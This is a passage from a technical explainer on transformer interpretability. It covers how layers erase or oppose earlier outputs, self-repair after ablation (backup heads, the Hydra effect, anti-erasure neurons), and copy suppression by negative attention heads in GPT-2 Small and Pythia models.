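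Later layers may also write new information in larger vectors, so that old information becomes relatively small without being erased. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found that the stream's length grows by about 4.5% per layer through most of GPT-2 XL. At that rate, a vector from layer 5 has shrunk to about a fifth of its original relative size by layer 41. Heimersheim and Turner guess that the growth happens because this is easier than canceling a vector exactly, which requires a layer to write the vector's exact negative even though normalization hides the stream's true scale. The growth wouldn't mislead direct attribution, which uses the final stream's scale and so already counts the old vector as small.

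### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Studies of larger models have found layers whose outputs partly oppose what is already in the residual stream, although most of this evidence is less specific than the gelu-4l result. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the stream it was added to. After a few early layers, most outputs in the first half of the model pointed partly against the stream, and around the middle they began to reinforce it. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports the same pattern across model sizes.

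Both papers describe the negative phase as erasing features, but they measure it with cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, −1 for opposite ones), which can't show which earlier component a layer is cancelling or whether the layer is responding to it at all. Csordás and colleagues also note that a layer may write new features while erasing old ones, and that the cosine would not detect the new ones.

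*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2025) compared pairs of layers instead. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to write partly against the layer just before it, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This opposition occurred mostly in the first two thirds of the network, and layers further apart showed none on average. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the effect. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

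To check that the next layer was responding to the previous one, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the previous layer's contribution to the next layer's input from zero to double. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the size of the contribution. They then estimated how the next layer responds to small changes in different directions. For many of the directions that made up most of the previous layer's output, the next layer either almost completely reversed the change or reinforced it by about half.

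They suggest that one layer writes several candidate features and the next uses context to remove the wrong ones. At "202" in "1,808,202", one layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove the two that don't fit. They did not test this, but they point out that freeing space is a poor explanation for such quick removal, because only one layer can use the information before it starts to disappear. In gelu-4l, by contrast, head 0.2's output lasts through all of layer 1.

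### Gates that leak

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, trace most of this opposition to a simpler cause, the activation function in gated MLPs. Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other recent models use this type of MLP. Each neuron reads the normalized stream $z$ twice, through an input vector $u$ and a gate vector $g$, and writes its output vector $d$ multiplied by

$$n = \phi(g\cdot z)\,(u\cdot z)$$

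The function $\phi$ is usually SiLU, $\phi(t) = t/(1+e^{-t})$. It is close to $t$ when $t$ is large, but slightly negative when $t$ is below zero. Suppose $u\cdot z = 2$. If the gate's input is 3, the gate is open and the neuron writes $5.7d$. If the gate's input is −1, the gate is closed, but the neuron still writes $-0.54d$.

The effect of this leak depends on where $d$ points. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, distinguish enrichment neurons, which detect a direction and add more of it, from depletion neurons, which remove it. A closed gate turns an enrichment neuron into a weak depletion neuron. By Dam and Gopalakrishnan's looser definition, 53% to 91% of neurons in the middle layers add to what they detect when their gates are open, but 62% to 83% of gates are closed at any token. The small subtractions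 add up, and in the gated models they studied, an MLP removes on average 15% to 46% of a direction in the stream.

They measured this response by removing the previous layer's output from the next MLP's input and seeing how much more the MLP then wrote along it. The table splits what a layer writes along the previous layer's output, as a fraction of that output's size, averaged over early and middle layers:

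| Model | Attention | MLP, with the previous output removed | Change when it is present | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.023 | +0.158 | −0.262 | −0.126 |
| Pythia-160M | +0.059 | +0.209 | −0.381 | −0.114 |
| GPT-2 Small | +0.182 | +0.216 | −0.135 | +0.263 |
| ProSparse-7B | −0.252 | +0.016 | −0.023 | −0.260 |

In Llama, the MLP would have reinforced the previous layer's output if it hadn't read that output. Neurons with closed gates account for most or all of the MLP's response to the previous layer in all ten gated models in the study. Pythia has no gates, but active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights produce a similar result, so leakage through closed gates isn't the only possible cause.

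The response is also not very selective. In every gated model, the next MLP removed at least as much of a layer's output when that output came from a different token as when it came from the current one. In the model and text that Patrawala and colleagues used, a whole layer removed about 34% of the previous layer's output for the current token, 35% of its output for another token, and 31% of a random direction. The other token's output also showed the same two groups of directions, reversed and reinforced. A layer that was removing particular wrong guesses should have responded differently to the current token's output. Dam and Gopalakrishnan note that they tested directions, and that layers could still respond selectively to individual features.

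The best evidence for the leak comes from retraining. When Qwen2.5-0.5B was trained further while the negative part of its activation function was gradually removed, the average cosine between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021. The same training with the function unchanged left it at −0.170. In Llama-3.2-1B, the same procedure eliminated the opposition in a single run. Both altered models predicted text worse, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats, so the leak may be useful to a model that has learned to rely on it.

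### Opposed directions are not the same as erasure

A layer erases an earlier output, in the causal sense, only if it writes against that output because the output is there. A negative cosine between the two layers' outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. In GPT-2 Small, neighbouring layers reinforce each other overall, but the MLPs still write 0.135 less along the previous layer's output because they read it. In ProSparse-7B, a version of Llama 2 with a different activation function, layers strongly oppose each other, but the MLPs show almost no such response. The opposition comes from attention, in a part of the output that is the same at every token. Two layers that each add a fixed vector could produce this opposition without either responding to the other.

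By this standard, the gelu-4l heads erase what earlier layers wrote. Many gated MLPs do too, although each MLP removes only part of what it reads. The cosines from Llama 3.1 70B show only that the directions are opposed.

Leaky gates and dedicated erasing heads can both shrink a head's output, and the head's direct attribution score will not reflect the loss, whether or not the removal is selective. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that an MLP two layers later still removes 90% to 95% as large a fraction of an output as the next MLP does, so the losses could build up. If three MLPs in a row each removed 26% of what was left, about 41% would remain. That figure is only illustrative, because MLPs amplify between a fifth and a third of individual directions, and these measurements were made in the residual stream. Measuring how much of a typical head's contribution to an answer survives to the logits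 requires an ablation.

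## Ablation studies of self-repair

An ablation can measure the loss from removing a component, but it can also change what the later layers write. Wang and colleagues discovered this while checking their IOI circuit for missing heads. Removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%.

### Heads that take over

They repeated their path patching on the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects, which they called backup name movers. These heads had behaved differently from one another in the undamaged model. Four behaved much like name movers, and two attended equally to "Mary" and "John" and copied both. Another attended more to the first "John", and the last seemed to track the subjects of clauses and copied the second "John".

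In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how backup heads take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' combined direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise preserved the answer, they removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Holding eight random heads instead lowered it by a further 0.27, but with so much variation (±0.37) that the true effect could be zero. The backups' contribution had grown by 1.11, about twice the 0.57 drop caused by blocking that growth, so other parts of the model presumably offset some of this second loss too.

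Measurements on the intact model would mostly have failed to identify the backups in advance. The best attribution score that Gong and colleagues tried, a gradient-based estimate of ablation effects, ranked a known backup above another head 66.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Ranking heads by how much their ablation effect grew after the name movers were removed raised this to 94.1%. Comparing each head's direct contribution before and after the removal gave 97.1%, although this is close to how Wang and colleagues originally chose the backups.

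Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This might lead the network to develop substitutes for the missing parts.

### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla 7B

McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in the 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, which was trained without any form of dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may still have encouraged it in GPT-2.

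Their prompts were 1,209 factual statements with the last word missing, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", where the answer is "baseball". For each of the model's 32 attention layers and 32 MLP layers, they calculated the direct contribution to the logit of the model's top prediction. They then replaced the layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts, for a total of about 1.2 million ablations.

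Ablating a layer usually lowered the logit by less than the layer had directly contributed, although the researchers had expected it to lower the logit by at least that much. The later layers must therefore have added more to the logit after the ablation, or subtracted less from it.

To find out which layers compensated, the researchers compared each later layer's direct contribution before and after the ablation. The total compensation is the sum of these changes.

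In their examples, ablating an attention layer such as layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers barely changed. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that regrew its heads. Many of the later MLPs had been lowering the logit of the top prediction, and they lowered it less after the ablation.

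How closely the compensation matched the lost contribution depended on depth. Early attention layers have large total effects but almost no direct ones, so there is little direct contribution to restore. The last few layers have too few layers after them to compensate for the loss. The match was close in the layers between. At layer 23, the size of the direct contribution explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts.

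The 92% is the share of the variation in recovery that the ablated contribution explains, not the share of the loss that the model recovered. If later layers restored exactly 0.7 for a contribution of 1 and 2.1 for a contribution of 3, the contribution would explain all of the variation, but the model would recover only 70% of the loss. The researchers estimate that recovery was about 70% in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest. The fitted slope was below one at every layer after layer 13, so ablation still did some damage.

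The roles of attention and MLPs also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When an early layer was ablated, changes in later attention layers contributed more to the compensation than changes in MLPs. By layer 22 the MLPs' response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 nearly all of the compensation came from MLPs that lowered the answer's logit less. Layer 23, which had the closest match, therefore shows little of the Hydra effect in the narrow sense of other attention heads increasing their contributions.

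These experiments remove whole layers, which is a drastic change, and test only one model on one kind of prompt. They also measure compensation only in the logits. McGrath and colleagues note that a later attention layer might also replace information that other components needed, and that testing this would require ablating several layers together.

### Self-repair in single heads

Rushing and Nanda suspected that smaller ablations would give cleaner results. They resample-ablated individual heads in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families, using text from The Pile instead of a single task. Their definition of self-repair is

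$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's own direct contribution. In their example of a head that contributes 0.5 but costs only 0.2 to ablate, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, or 60% of the lost contribution. For the same head, other changes in the logit would mean:

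| Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
| −0.2 | +0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | +0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | +0.6 | Overshoot: the model does better without the head |
| −0.8 | −0.3 | Breakage: later components make the loss worse |

The signs reverse for a head that lowers the correct token's logit. If a head directly contributes −0.5 to that logit and ablating it raises the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.3, because the rest of the model offsets 0.3 of the expected 0.5 gain.

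The definition counts everything except the change in the head's own output. It therefore includes the rescaling by the final normalization.

On average over a million tokens, ablating many of the heads in Pythia-1B lowered the logit by less than those heads had directly contributed to it. The other models showed the same pattern, mainly in their later layers. Self-repair was usually partial, so ablation still caused a small but noticeable drop.

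The averages hide large differences between tokens, even for a single head in Pythia-410M. Sometimes the repair was negligible, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Some heads showed no clear relation between their direct contribution on a token and the effect of ablating them. Head 20.14 was one of these, even though its direct contributions were substantial. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule such as "late heads get 70% of their direct effect back" is false.

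Some of this scatter may come from the ablation method, since individual replacements can give very different results. But this is unlikely to explain why only some heads show a clear average relation.

### Neurons that erase less

McGrath and colleagues had observed whole MLP layers compensating for an ablation by lowering the answer's logit less than they normally do. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure and traced it to individual neurons. No component takes over the ablated component's work, just as none did in the four-entry model when deleting head A made head B inactive.

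They first ablated head 10.11 in Pythia-160M, which comes just before the final MLP. For each of the tokens where that MLP compensated most, they found the neuron that compensated most. It usually contributed negatively to the correct token in the normal run and less negatively after the ablation. The MLP's total contribution to the correct token was nearly always positive, so the total alone would not have shown that some neurons contributed negatively.

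They then ablated one late head in each of four models and ranked the final MLP's neurons by how much of the head's lost contribution each one restored. A few neurons often accounted for much of the self-repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron of the layer's 11,008 restored at least 10% of head 30.8's contribution in over 40% of cases.

Ranking the neurons separately on every token exaggerates this concentration, because if thousands of neurons change slightly at random, some will always appear to help a lot. Rushing and Nanda point out that the top neurons' contributions can add up to more than the whole repair, since other neurons change in the opposite direction. They estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the final layer hardly change and the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel out.

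The helpful neurons also differ between prompts. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the examined tokens. Anti-erasure explains only part of the neurons' compensation. In Llama-7B, only the top-ranked neuron typically had a negative contribution before the ablation, so the others must mostly have helped by adding more to the answer's logit.

Erasure also varies between tokens, which could make self-repair vary too. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many pairs of neighbouring layers in Llama 3.1 8B wrote in opposing directions, with a cosine below −0.1. The average was 12.4 pairs at a line break and 7.6 at the word "sustainability". If an ablation works partly by stopping erasure, there should be more erasure to stop at some tokens than at others. Nobody has yet compared these counts with the amount of self-repair at the same tokens.

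### How much repair depends on the model and the task

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared self-repair across six Pythia models on the IOI task. The models rely on their name-copying heads to different degrees, so removing the same number of heads from each would make the comparison unfair. The researchers instead removed or weakened enough heads in each model to delete roughly 0.8 of direct contribution to the logit difference. They then measured the drop in the logit difference twice, once with the rest of the model free to respond and once with the main backup heads held at their normal outputs.

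| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss in logit difference | Share repaired | Loss with backup heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative loss means that the logit difference rose. The three smaller models recovered more than they lost, while the two largest recovered only about a third. Most of the drop in recovery occurs between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, but with only one trained model at each size, it isn't clear how regular the trend is. Size is also not the only factor. Chinchilla 7B recovered about 70% in its middle layers, although that result came from factual prompts and the ablation of whole layers.

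Backup heads still matter in the larger models. In Pythia-12B, the changes in all the responding attention heads added up to only 0.07, but holding the main backup heads fixed raised the loss by 0.30. A small total can therefore include large responses that cancel out, although holding a head fixed also affects later components.

Changes in later components and the final normalization together accounted for nearly all of the repair. In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads led to 0.97 of repair. Other heads and MLPs contributed 0.51 of this, weaker copy suppression contributed 0.32, and normalization contributed most of the rest.

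In all these experiments, ablation may put the model into a state that no text would produce, and Rushing and Nanda suspect that this causes some of the apparent self-repair. Gupta and colleagues also tried milder damage by storing the weights of selected heads at very low precision, so that the heads still worked but less accurately. In Pythia-410M, damaging ten heads this way reduced their direct contribution by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54. So repair doesn't require deleting a head's output, though the rounding was deliberately crude.

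Not every circuit seems to have a backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how four models distinguish living from nonliving things. After removing the connections in the main circuit, the researchers searched the rest of each model with the same method, and the best replacement circuits performed close to zero. The study notes that the search could have missed a larger or more spread-out backup. Removing a whole circuit is also a harsher test than removing its final heads. The IOI backups probably depend on the same earlier heads as the name movers, so they might fail such a test too. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that previous token heads and induction heads don't seem to undergo self-repair either.

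### Which number is the component's importance?

Suppose an attention layer contributes 2 to the answer's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.6. Rushing and Nanda say that the layer's "true effect" is then unclear.

One view is that ablation understates what the layer does, because the model's answer came from the layer's output and whatever would have replaced that output did not act. McGrath and colleagues warn against concluding from a small ablation effect that a component is unimportant, and suggest that more important components may be more likely to have others that compensate for their loss. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* illustrates the problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. Stopping Suzy wouldn't have saved the bottle, because Billy's rock would have broken it instead, but few people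 would conclude that Suzy's rock did nothing.

The opposing view is that a contribution should count for little if other components always offset it. McGrath and colleagues also argue this, writing that if later MLPs reliably undo part of a layer's output, the layer's direct effect on the logits is no longer a simple guide to what it does. In another example from *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that fits this case, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder made the hiker duck, and ducking saved the hiker's life, but it would be odd to credit the boulder with the hiker's survival.

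As in the toy models, ablation is the better measure of a component's contribution when the compensation comes from weaker erasure, while direct attribution is better when a substitute acts only after the ablation. The Chinchilla results contain both kinds of compensation. At layer 23, nearly all of it came from weaker erasure, so the ablation loss is the fairer measure. For earlier layers, other attention layers compensated, so the ablation loss probably understates the contribution.

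The classification can be disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) agree that ablation can understate a component's importance, but argue that apparent backups were already opposing the component in the normal run. McGrath and colleagues suggest using theories of actual causality, which try to define what caused a particular event.

Self-repair may do only limited harm to circuit discovery. Rushing and Nanda point out that finding a circuit only requires deciding which components matter, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes 2, most others contribute less than 0.01, and the cutoff is 0.1. Even if the model repairs 70% of the loss from ablating the main head, that head still scores 0.6 and stays in the circuit.

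This reassurance depends on repair being partial. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge that repair can be complete or overshoot on narrow tasks, and that components near the cutoff may end up on the wrong side of it if the model repairs some more than others. IOI is one such narrow task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted name mover 9.6 in their patching experiments, the logit difference improved, so a search that ablated one head at a time could discard that head.

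Searching again after each removal would catch some of these cases. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* notes that a component that becomes active only when another fails is relatively easy to find, because researchers can ablate the known components and see what now affects the output. If two components are both active and each is enough alone, researchers have no known component to start from and would have to test combinations. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs.

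## Negative heads and copy suppression

A search that keeps only the components a model seems to need can also discard heads that push against the right answer. In the IOI task, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (often written L10H7 and L11H10) attend to "Mary" as the name movers do, but lower its logit. Patching by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed that GPT-2 Small would do better at this task without head 10.7.

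It is odd for training to produce such a head. Wang and colleagues guessed that these heads let the model hedge, which reduces its loss when its prediction is wrong. McDougall and colleagues studied head 10.7 on ordinary text and concluded that lowering the logit for "Mary" is one case of something the head does everywhere. They use "negative head" for any attention head that mainly reduces the model's confidence in particular tokens.

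### Why searches for helpful components miss them

Direct attribution gives every component a signed score, so a strongly negative head is as easy to see as a strongly positive one. Researchers will miss it only if they list just the largest positive scores.

Automated searches can also miss negative heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes ACDC, an algorithm that tries removing a model's connections one by one and leaves out those that matter less than some threshold. Removing a negative head counts as an improvement if the aim is to keep the logit difference high. With that aim, ACDC found neither of the two negative heads at any threshold.

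Another version of ACDC uses the KL divergence, which compares the original output probabilities $p$ with the altered ones $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_w p(w)\log\frac{p(w)}{q(w)}$$

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise, so it detects a change whether the right answer becomes more or less likely. ACDC did find the negative heads with it, but only at a low threshold that also included many heads Wang and colleagues had not documented. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports that a search based on learned features found both negative heads, and presents this as an advantage over ACDC.

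The usual check on a finished circuit, comparing its logit difference with the whole model's, may not reveal that negative heads are missing either. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup heads. The simpler circuit's logit difference was within 0.1 of the whole model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away. Omitting heads with opposite effects can leave the total almost unchanged. The simpler circuit did worse when the researchers removed groups of heads from both the circuit and the model, because the model's performance then fell much less than the circuit's.

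A suppressive head can also get a positive score. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium attends to the repeated name, "John", and lowers its logit, which raises the logit difference. The earlier heads that influence this head are mostly different from those that influence the model's name movers.

### "All's fair in love and"

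McDougall and colleagues explain head 10.7 with the prompt "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

1. Earlier layers predict "love", a word that is already in the text.
2. At "and", the residual stream now contains this prediction. Head 10.7 computes its query from the stream and attends back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

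They call this copy suppression. The same steps explain the IOI result, except that the copied word, "Mary", is the right answer there, so suppression lowers the correct logit, though not enough to change the model's top prediction.

To see how common this is, they ran the model on OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training data, and looked at the 5% of predictions where the head had the greatest effect. These accounted for half of the head's total benefit to the loss. In a sample of them, 80% met three conditions that match the three steps:

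- One of the ten tokens the model favoured most just before head 10.7, according to the logit lens, had already appeared in the text.
- That token was among the two that the head attended to most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

In one case the text read "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowered a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

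The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. Most heads in GPT-2 Small's last three layers have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions. Heads 8.10 and 9.5 have a harmful direct effect on the majority, although both help on average. A negative attribution on one task is therefore weak evidence about whether the model benefits from a head.

McDougall and colleagues concentrated on what head 10.7 writes to the logits because path ablation had shown that most of the head's effect on the loss is direct. The effect is small in absolute terms, less than 0.02 nats per token.

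Up to half of the remaining, indirect effect involves head 11.10, which also suppresses copying. Once head 10.7 has reduced the prediction of "love", head 11.10 has less to suppress. When the researchers blocked head 10.7's influence on later components but kept its direct effect, both heads could suppress the same token. The loss rose about twice as much as when they left the connection to head 11.10 intact.

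### Evidence from the weights

What an attention head writes normally depends on the prompt. McDougall and colleagues removed this dependence by imagining that head 10.7 attends to one position only, and that this position holds information about a single token. The head's effect on every logit then follows from the weights, apart from the normalization scale:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

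Here $W_E$ holds the token embeddings, $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_U$ is the unembedding. Each column gives the change in all 50,257 logits when the head attends to one token. The diagonal entry is the change in that token's own logit.

They included the first MLP because GPT-2 Small seems to use that layer's output more than the raw embedding to identify tokens. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream just after this MLP slightly lowered the loss, from 3.047 to 3.044.

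For 84.70% of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative in its column, compared with 0.02% expected by chance. Attending to one of these tokens would therefore lower its logit more than almost any other token's. For 98.86% of tokens, the diagonal entry was in the most negative 5% of its column. Oskin's controls showed that a random token also receives a large total of negative contributions, but head 10.7 specifically suppresses the token it attends to.

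The exceptions include many function words, such as "of", "the" and "in". On real text, when the head gave a token more than 10% of its attention, that token was among the ten most suppressed 78.24% of the time, which is close to the figure from the weights.

In 42% of cases on real text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed, but another token was suppressed more. That token was usually related to the attended one, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues therefore suspect that the head suppresses a word together with its close variants.

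They tested the head's attention in a similar way. The query was one token's unembedding direction, which stands for a residual stream that predicts this token, and the key was the first MLP's output for another token:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each row corresponds to a token the model might predict and shows how strongly the head would then attend to each token in the vocabulary. The diagonal entry was the largest in 95.72% of rows, so if the model predicts "love", for example, the head would attend to an earlier "love" more than to any other token.

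The head appears to respond to a prediction of "love" rather than to the word's presence. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the head might instead be matching similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using the first MLP's output for the query as well as the key. The diagonal entries then stood out much less, which is evidence against simple matching.

Real inputs are more complicated than these idealized ones. On text where the head was most useful, the researchers kept only the part of each key input that lay along the first MLP's output for the token. Attention to the important tokens fell by a median of 0.09, from an average of 0.21. The weights are good evidence that the mechanism exists, but they leave a good deal of the head's attention on real text unexplained.

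### What the 76.9% figure means

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this mechanism covers, McDougall and colleagues built an ablation that deletes everything except copy suppression. At each position, they split the head's output by source token, as direct attribution does, and then made two cuts:

- They kept the vectors from the 5% of source tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, according to the logit lens, and replaced the vectors from all other tokens with averages.
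- They projected each remaining vector onto the unembedding direction of its own source token, and kept the result only if it was negative.

In the example, the head's output at "and" shrinks to the part that comes from "love" and lowers "love".

They compared the result with mean-ablating the head's whole direct effect. If $\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}$ is the average KL divergence from the normal output when only copy suppression remains, and $\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}$ is the average under the full mean ablation, then

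$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{CS}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{MA}}} = 76.9\%$$

If deleting the head's direct effect moved the output by 0.100 on average, keeping only copy suppression would move it by 0.023. Limiting only the source tokens preserved 95.2% of the effect, and limiting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%. In the 1% of cases where deleting the head mattered most, limiting both preserved 88.1%.

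The 76.9% figure is based on KL divergence, which for small changes grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. An ablation that preserved exactly half of every logit change would therefore leave about a quarter of the divergence and score about 75%. So the figure is not the share of each logit change that the mechanism reproduces, or the share of tokens on which the head suppresses copying.

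How much of the head's effect the ablation preserved depends on the measure. It preserved 82% of the net effect on the loss, but only 45% when the researchers counted the size of the change on each token regardless of direction. McDougall and colleagues point out that a head can change the loss a lot while barely affecting the KL divergence. For instance, if the correct token's probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, the loss rises by 0.69, but almost no probability has moved. Their ablation is likely to miss such cases because it keeps only strongly predicted tokens.

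The score should also be compared with a baseline higher than zero. The same kind of ablation preserved more than half of the effect for many of the other heads in the last three layers, even though most of them are not negative heads. Head 10.7 scored highest, at 76.9%, but any head that writes about the tokens it attends to would probably get part of that score.

The ablation also keeps the head's actual attention weights, so it does not test where they come from. When the researchers recomputed the attention using only the unembedding direction of each source token, they preserved 25%. Adding the directions of related words and fitting a scale and an offset for every vocabulary token raised this to 61%. In 39 of the 57 worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalized word. The researchers took this as a sign that the approximation had missed cases of copy suppression, not that the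 head had some other function.

### How copy suppression produces self-repair

Copy suppression leads to self-repair without any component taking over the ablated heads' function. If an ablation stops the name movers from predicting "Mary", the negative heads no longer have a prediction to suppress, which offsets part of the drop in the "Mary" logit.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much this matters in IOI. Let $x_c$ be a later component's direct contribution to the logit difference in the normal run and $y_c$ its contribution after ablating the name movers. The component's share of the repair is

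$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)}$$

where the sum covers all the components after the name movers. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39%. If the later components' contributions rose by 2 in total, the two negative heads would supply 0.78 of that. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues' figure was about a third.

Backup heads supply much of the rest. When the name movers write the correct answer, "Mary", negative heads attend to "Mary" more and backup heads attend to it less. Ablating the name movers therefore makes the negative heads suppress "Mary" less and the backup heads promote it more.

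This account does not fully explain one of Wang and colleagues' results. After they removed the name movers, head 10.7 slightly favoured the right name. If the head had only stopped suppressing "Mary", its effect would have dropped to zero. Perhaps it was now lowering "John" a little more than "Mary".

Most backup heads are not controlled by how much of the unembedding direction for "Mary" is in the residual stream, which is the quantity direct attribution measures. McDougall and colleagues tested whether they were, as in the simplest version of the theory, by changing the later heads' queries as the ablation would but leaving out any change along the "Mary" direction. Most backup heads still responded in much the same way.

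Adding more of name mover 9.9's output along the "Mary" direction to the negative heads' query input made them attend more to "Mary". But the part of the name movers' output perpendicular to that direction also affects their attention, and the researchers don't know what it represents. So a name mover's direct attribution, which measures how strongly it predicts "Mary", isn't enough to calculate how later heads will respond.

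### Calibration and why negative heads form

Most attention heads make GPT-2 Small more confident, but head 10.7 makes it less confident. McDougall and colleagues subtracted each head's direct contribution from the final logits and recalculated the entropy. Head 10.7 increased the entropy more clearly than any other head, and heads 11.10 and 8.10 also stood out.

They also measured overconfidence, the extent to which the model's probabilities exceed how often it is right. Most heads raise it, and head 10.7 lowers it. (The paper adds that removing the head's direct effect turns the model from overconfident to underconfident. That can't be right if the head lowers overconfidence, so one of the two statements probably has the wrong sign.)

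Unlike entropy neurons, head 10.7 reduces confidence by lowering particular tokens, which direct attribution can detect.

Reducing overconfidence might be why such heads form, or it might be a side effect of something else. McDougall and colleagues offer three theories.

**Overconfidence.** Extra confidence lowers the loss slightly when the model is right and raises it much more when the model is wrong. With two candidate tokens and a gap of 5 between their logits, the loss is 0.007 if the favourite is right and 5.007 if it is wrong. Narrowing the gap to 4 raises the loss by 0.011 in the first case and lowers it by 0.989 in the second, so it reduces the average loss if the model is wrong more than about 1.1% of the time.

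One theory is that negative heads form to correct naive copying. A word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, and early layers might learn to predict repeats too readily. For example, they might favor completing "All's fair in love and" with "love" instead of "war".

In GPT-2, a token's embedding is also its unembedding direction, so the embedding directly promotes a repeat of the current token. Negative heads might offset this effect. But that can't fully explain copy suppression, because McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of it in Pythia models, which have separate embedding and unembedding matrices.

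The head often doesn't suppress function words, which is consistent with all three theories. Function words have small unembedding vectors, which fits the first and third, and seeing "the" once doesn't make another "the" more likely, which fits the second.

McDougall and colleagues proposed looking at models partway through training to see whether negative heads form alongside copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) did this for IOI in three Pythia models. For a period early in training, all three tended to rank the repeated name above the correct one. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M ranked the correct name higher on only 32% of prompts, although its general loss was improving steadily.

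A group of copying heads was partly responsible. Replacing their outputs at the last position with averages raised the logit difference by 0.80. When the researchers changed the name that these heads read at the first mention, their contribution moved towards the new one, which confirmed that they were copying.

Dahiya and Blondin then took the head that helps most by lowering the repeated name in the finished model, head 8.9, and traced it back through training:

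| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Projection onto the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.009 | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.34 |
| 143,000 (end) | 0.934 | −6.22 |

The head did almost nothing while the copying was most harmful, and became active as the model recovered. Putting the head's final weights into the step-2,000 checkpoint raised the logit difference from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to the final value. The same experiment gave 68% in Pythia-410M and 41% in Pythia-1B.

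The naive copying theory predicts this order. The results also fit the overconfidence theory poorly, at least for these prompts. At step 2,000, the model gave the repeated name an average probability of only 2.4%, far below the range where more confidence stops helping.

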